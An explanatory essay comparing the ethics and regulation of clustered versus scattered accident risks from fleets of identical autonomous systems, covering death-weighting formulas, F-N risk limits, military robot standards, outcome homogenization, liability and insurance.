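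A large accident can overwhelm hospitals, which is a reason to expect more deaths but doesn't make each death worse. If the clustered fleet's 10,000 deaths already include people who died waiting for treatment, counting the overwhelmed hospitals again would exaggerate the harm.

In *Evaluating Alternatives Involving Potential Fatalities*, Keeney (1980) distinguishes the direct, personal impact of deaths from their indirect impact on society. Someone who counts every death equally can still think the clustered fleet is worse because of its indirect effects. The company would probably have to stop every car until engineers found the fault, leaving people who relied on the service without transport. A town that lost 10,000 people at once would also lose many of the nurses, teachers and relatives who would normally help the survivors.

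One large accident could also destroy trust in a technology that saves lives overall. Lin and colleagues warned in 2008 that disastrous early failures of autonomous robots would cause "popular shock and cultural upheaval". If a self-driving fleet prevented 100 deaths a year and a disaster kept it off the road for ten years, another 1,000 people would die.

The best reason to prefer the scattered fleet is probably that its company can learn from each crash. If engineers halve the number of deaths every year, the fleet would kill about 20 people in ten years. The clustered fleet is equally dangerous this year, but its engineers have no crash to learn from until one accident kills 10,000 people, so it would still kill an average of about 100 people over ten years.

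The clustered fleet's risk is also much harder to estimate. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 years without a disaster to show with 95% confidence that the yearly chance was below one in 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that the true figure is one in 100 rather than one in 1,000, the expected number of deaths rises from ten to 19 a year. If the estimate for the scattered fleet were also ten times too low, the error would become obvious within a year or two.

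These reasons make the clustered fleet worse even if every life is worth the same. They also depend on the circumstances. A large accident might be no worse than the same number of deaths in separate accidents if it left hospitals and public trust intact and engineers could not have learned from smaller accidents how to prevent it.

### Weighting deaths by the size of the accident

Some analysts have tried to put all this into one formula, in which an accident that kills N people has a social cost of

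N^α

The comparison depends almost entirely on the value someone chooses for α, which determines how much worse large accidents are. If α is 1, both fleets have an expected harm of ten a year. If α is 1.2, the clustered fleet's expected harm rises to 63, and if α is 2, it rises to 100,000, while the scattered fleet's stays at ten.

In *Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents*, Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1984) argue from a number of empirical studies that no formula based only on N is justified, including those that follow the common view that α should be above 1. One of their reasons is that people treat accidents as signals of future trouble, so an accident with few victims can do a lot of damage to society if it makes worse ones seem likely.

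Cruise's accident in October 2023 injured one person and killed nobody. With N = 0 deaths, the formula gives it a cost of zero. Yet California suspended the company's permits within weeks, partly because the state said Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

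Public reactions to accidents can be mistaken, as the decision to drive rather than fly after September 11 often was. But treating an accident as a sign of further risk makes more sense for a fleet than for human drivers. The Cruise crash revealed a fault in all 950 cars, whereas a drunk driver's crash is little evidence of how anyone else drives.

Regulators of chemical plants and other hazardous sites often use a graph instead. They plot F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, against N, and set a limit that the curve should not cross. In 2001, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), proposed a well-known limit. It would regard the risk from a single major industrial site as intolerable if the estimated chance of an accident killing 50 or more people were above one in 5,000 a year.

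The clustered fleet's chance is five times that limit. The limit does not apply to the scattered fleet, which never kills 50 people at once. HSE's guidance also treats a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death as broadly acceptable for an individual. Both fleets meet that standard, so they differ only on the limit for large accidents.

HSE's limit applies only to accidents that kill 50 or more people, so it must be extended into a line to compare accidents of other sizes. One option is to require accidents that kill ten times as many people to be ten times rarer. The limit would then be one accident per 100 years for accidents that kill one person, and one per million years for those that kill 10,000. By this standard the two fleets would be equally bad, because each would exceed its limit by a factor of 1,000.

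The Netherlands long used a steeper line for hazardous sites, on which accidents ten times as large had to be 100 times rarer. With that slope, the scattered fleet would exceed the limit by a factor of 20 and the clustered fleet by a factor of 200,000. Choosing the slope is much like choosing α, and Slovic and his co-authors' objection applies to both. The graph is still useful because a company that uses it must estimate how bad its worst accident could be.

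A regulator also has to decide what counts as one fleet. Five unrelated fleets could each meet HSE's limit with a one-in-5,000 chance of a major accident, but together they would be about as likely to have one as the clustered fleet. If all five ran the same software, one trigger might affect them all. The limit should therefore cover all the units that one trigger could affect, even if they have different owners.

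### The 2008 standard for deployment

Lin and colleagues set the standard that military robots' mistakes be "on average, no worse than" a typical soldier's. This standard does not distinguish between the two fleets. Suppose soldiers doing the same work would mistakenly kill 12 civilians a year. Robots that replaced them and caused deaths in the same pattern as either fleet would pass, with an average of ten deaths a year. The robots with the clustered pattern would probably look better, because testing would almost certainly record no deaths.

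Another condition in the same chapter could distinguish them. Lin and colleagues say that deploying robots would be immoral if the robots posed a more serious risk to civilians than ordinary collateral damage from human soldiers. They also reject robots that attack indiscriminately or disproportionately, comparing their effects to those of landmines and nuclear weapons. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing 10,000 civilians seems to fail this test, however low the average death toll is.

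Lin and colleagues do not say whether an army should judge each robot separately or the force as a whole. An army that judged them separately might accept each robot because it could kill only a few people, even though a shared fault could make thousands of them kill at once.

The standard therefore needs to limit the harm one fault could do across the whole force, as well as the average harm. Ordinary testing cannot show that the robots meet the limit on a single fault, so the evidence would have to come from their design. Engineers would need to work out which triggers could reach many robots, what the robots would do and how quickly somebody could stop them. An army could also restrict how many robots run the same software, to reduce the damage a shared fault could do.

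A fair comparison would include the mistakes that human soldiers make together. For example, a mistaken order or a wrong map can lead a whole unit to attack the wrong village. But soldiers who see that something is wrong can refuse to attack, whereas identical robots may all make the same mistake.

### When a safer fleet kills different people

Even a fleet that reduces total deaths may kill people who would otherwise have lived. Lin (2013), in *The Ethics of Saving Lives With Autonomous Cars*, supposes that autonomous cars halve the number of US road deaths, from about 32,000 a year. The net saving of 16,000 lives might consist of 20,000 people saved and 4,000 deaths that human drivers would not have caused.

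Lin compares this with the philosopher Derek Parfit's *non-identity problem*. A policy of using up a natural resource seems to wrong future generations, even though they may not be worse off than they would have been. Under a different policy, people would have had children at different times, so most of those future people would never have existed. Lin thinks the case of the cars is more striking, because the new victims already exist and would have gone on living.

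The net number of lives saved doesn't seem to settle the question. Lin imagines cars that save all 32,000 of the original victims but kill 31,000 other people. He doubts that people would readily accept this, even though it saves 1,000 lives overall. Requiring the cars to save two or three lives for every new death would avoid this result, but he sees no principle for choosing one ratio over another.

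He still defends the cars. He argues that most people now killed in accidents die through bad luck, so there is no reason why they should die rather than somebody else. He also argues that nobody has a right never to be the victim of an accident.

This is a good defence when the new victims are as random as the old ones. It is weaker if a company knows that its software often overlooks a certain group and deploys it anyway. People in that group could reasonably complain that the company exposed them to a danger it could have removed, even if they had no right to complete safety.

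### Risks that people never agreed to

Lin and colleagues use smoking to explain why consent matters. Second-hand smoke is more objectionable than smoking, even if it is less dangerous, because the people who breathe it in did not choose to. Lin and colleagues ask whether people at risk from robots would reasonably consent to the risk, and whether they would know about it. If they would not know, the people who do may have a duty to tell them.

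Lin and colleagues conclude that an army does not need civilians' informed consent to deploy autonomous systems in war. The laws of war require armies to try to minimise accidental harm to civilians but give civilians no right to know how much danger they face. Lin and colleagues add that telling an enemy's population about the danger might even look like terrorism. They leave open whether an army should warn its own soldiers about an unusual risk, and whether consent means much when soldiers generally cannot refuse an order.

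The answer for civilians does not carry over to a city street, where the laws of war do not apply. No company could ask every pedestrian for permission, and pedestrians never individually agreed to human drivers either, so a public decision by an elected government is probably the best substitute for individual consent. To make an informed decision, the public needs to know about the worst plausible accident as well as the average. A city that knew only to expect ten deaths a year could not tell which of the two fleets it was accepting.

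### Failing the same people repeatedly

An average can also hide a high risk to a few people. Suppose a fleet's software overlooks a pedestrian in one of every million encounters, but all of those failures involve people with an unusual mobility aid, who make up one in 1,000 pedestrians. The software would then overlook these people in one of every 1,000 encounters. If one of them walked in front of five robotaxis a day, the software would miss them nearly twice a year.

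Switching to another company's cars might not help if their software has the same weakness. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) study this problem in *Picking on the Same Person*. They call it *outcome homogenization*, meaning that the same people get a bad result from every system they deal with. Their main example is a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects. Kleinberg and Raghavan had modelled how a shared algorithm harms employers, but in this example the harm falls on applicants.

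Human employers are biased too, but some more than others. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in decisions about whom to interview. An applicant whom one firm treats unfairly may therefore succeed at another, but this is less likely if both firms use the same software.

Bommasani and colleagues measure how much different systems fail the same people. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. If three systems each fail 10% of people independently, all three should fail 0.1% of people. If all three fail 2% of people instead, the measure is 20.

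The researchers then tested whether sharing training data makes this worse. They compared several models trained on the same records with models that were each trained on their own set of records, of the same size and from the same source. The tests covered 1,000 German credit contracts, US census data on 3.6 million people and the records of 21,790 law students. On the census data, three models predicted whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty threshold and whether they had health insurance. The researchers tried four types of model and averaged 25 trials for each amount of training data.

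Models that shared records generally failed the same people more often than models that did not, even though the two groups' overall error rates were almost identical. The difference shrank with larger training sets, and in some tests it disappeared or reversed. In the census tests, the ratio was close to 1 for racial groups but higher for individuals. A company that checked only its systems' accuracy, or their treatment of racial groups, could therefore miss the people they repeatedly failed.

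Sharing a whole model gave mixed results. The researchers adapted CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, to recognise earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The adapted models shared fewer failures than models trained from scratch, the opposite of what the researchers expected. They suggest that CLIP's much larger training set kept the adapted models from learning quirks of the celebrity photographs. In a separate test on text, the researchers built all the models from one language model, RoBERTa. These models shared the most failures when the researchers left RoBERTa unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top of it.

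These experiments used research datasets and simple prediction tasks, so they do not show how often deployed systems fail the same people. But they give some reason to think shared data can concentrate harm on the same people without changing the average amount of harm. This weakens Lin's defence of safer fleets, because those fleets may not harm people at random.

Bommasani and colleagues draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that a just society lets people relate to one another as equals. One rejection does not prevent people from doing so, but someone who can never get a job or a loan cannot take part in society on equal terms. The researchers accept that rejecting a person everywhere is sometimes justified, as when someone who has not passed the bar exam applies for jobs as a lawyer. No comparable reason could justify cars that repeatedly fail to detect the same pedestrian.

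### Who is responsible for a shared fault

Lin and colleagues list many people who might be blamed when a military robot harms someone by mistake, from its designers to the president. They argue that the robot is a tool, so the commanding officer who chose to deploy it is responsible, unless the harm came from a programming or manufacturing defect that the officer did not know about. They were replying to the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who had argued that nobody could fairly be held responsible for an autonomous robot's war crimes, so using such robots would be immoral.

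A shared fault will often fit that exception. If robots under 50 different officers all make the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be one design decision than 50 separate decisions to deploy them. That suggests the manufacturer is responsible, though it may be hard to blame any one employee when nobody understands the whole program.

Courts face a similar problem with civilian machines. In December 2017, a Cruise car in San Francisco began to change lanes at 12 mph, then returned to its original lane and clipped a motorcyclist, Oscar Nilsson, who had moved into the gap. The police blamed Nilsson, but he sued General Motors, claiming that the car itself had driven negligently. Many legal scholars think negligence law will be hard to apply in such cases, because a victim might have to find one mistake among millions of lines of code. Some want to replace it with rules that make manufacturers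 pay regardless of fault.

Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that existing law can handle accidents involving autonomous machines. His title adapts *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a rule that lets a court infer negligence from the accident. These machines record their surroundings in detail, so a court can often judge who was at fault without examining the code. Casey points to more than 80 accidents involving automated vehicles in California and says conventional legal analysis dealt with all of them.

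Shared software may make the inference easier, since the same mistake in several cars is strong evidence of a faulty design. But negligence means a failure to take reasonable care, and careful testing can miss a rare defect. A court might know exactly what the cars did and still decide that the company acted reasonably, leaving the victims without compensation. A rule that makes manufacturers pay regardless of fault would avoid this. Casey's examples are also separate accidents, so they are weak evidence of how courts would handle one disaster with 10,000 victims.

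Winning in court also does not help victims if the company cannot pay. If each death leads to a $5 million claim, both fleets cost an average of $50 million a year. An insurer with $100 million available could pay for 20 deaths, and the scattered fleet would exceed that about once in 600 years. A disaster in the clustered fleet would cost $50 billion, or 1,000 years of premiums at $50 million a year. If investors wanted a 5% annual return for keeping $50 billion available, their return alone would cost $2.5 billion a year, 50 times the average loss.

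Insurers usually manage risk by covering many customers whose losses are unrelated. Covering ten robotaxi companies instead of one protects an insurer much less if they all run the same software. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, Parametrix estimated that insurance would cover only about 10% to 20% of the largest US companies' losses.

The United States deals with a similar problem in nuclear power by combining private insurance with an industry-wide fund and a cap on liability. A cap makes the business easier to insure, but victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it, and companies have less reason to prevent their worst accidents. If a government offered robotaxi companies a cap, it could reasonably ask them in return to limit how many cars a single fault can affect.
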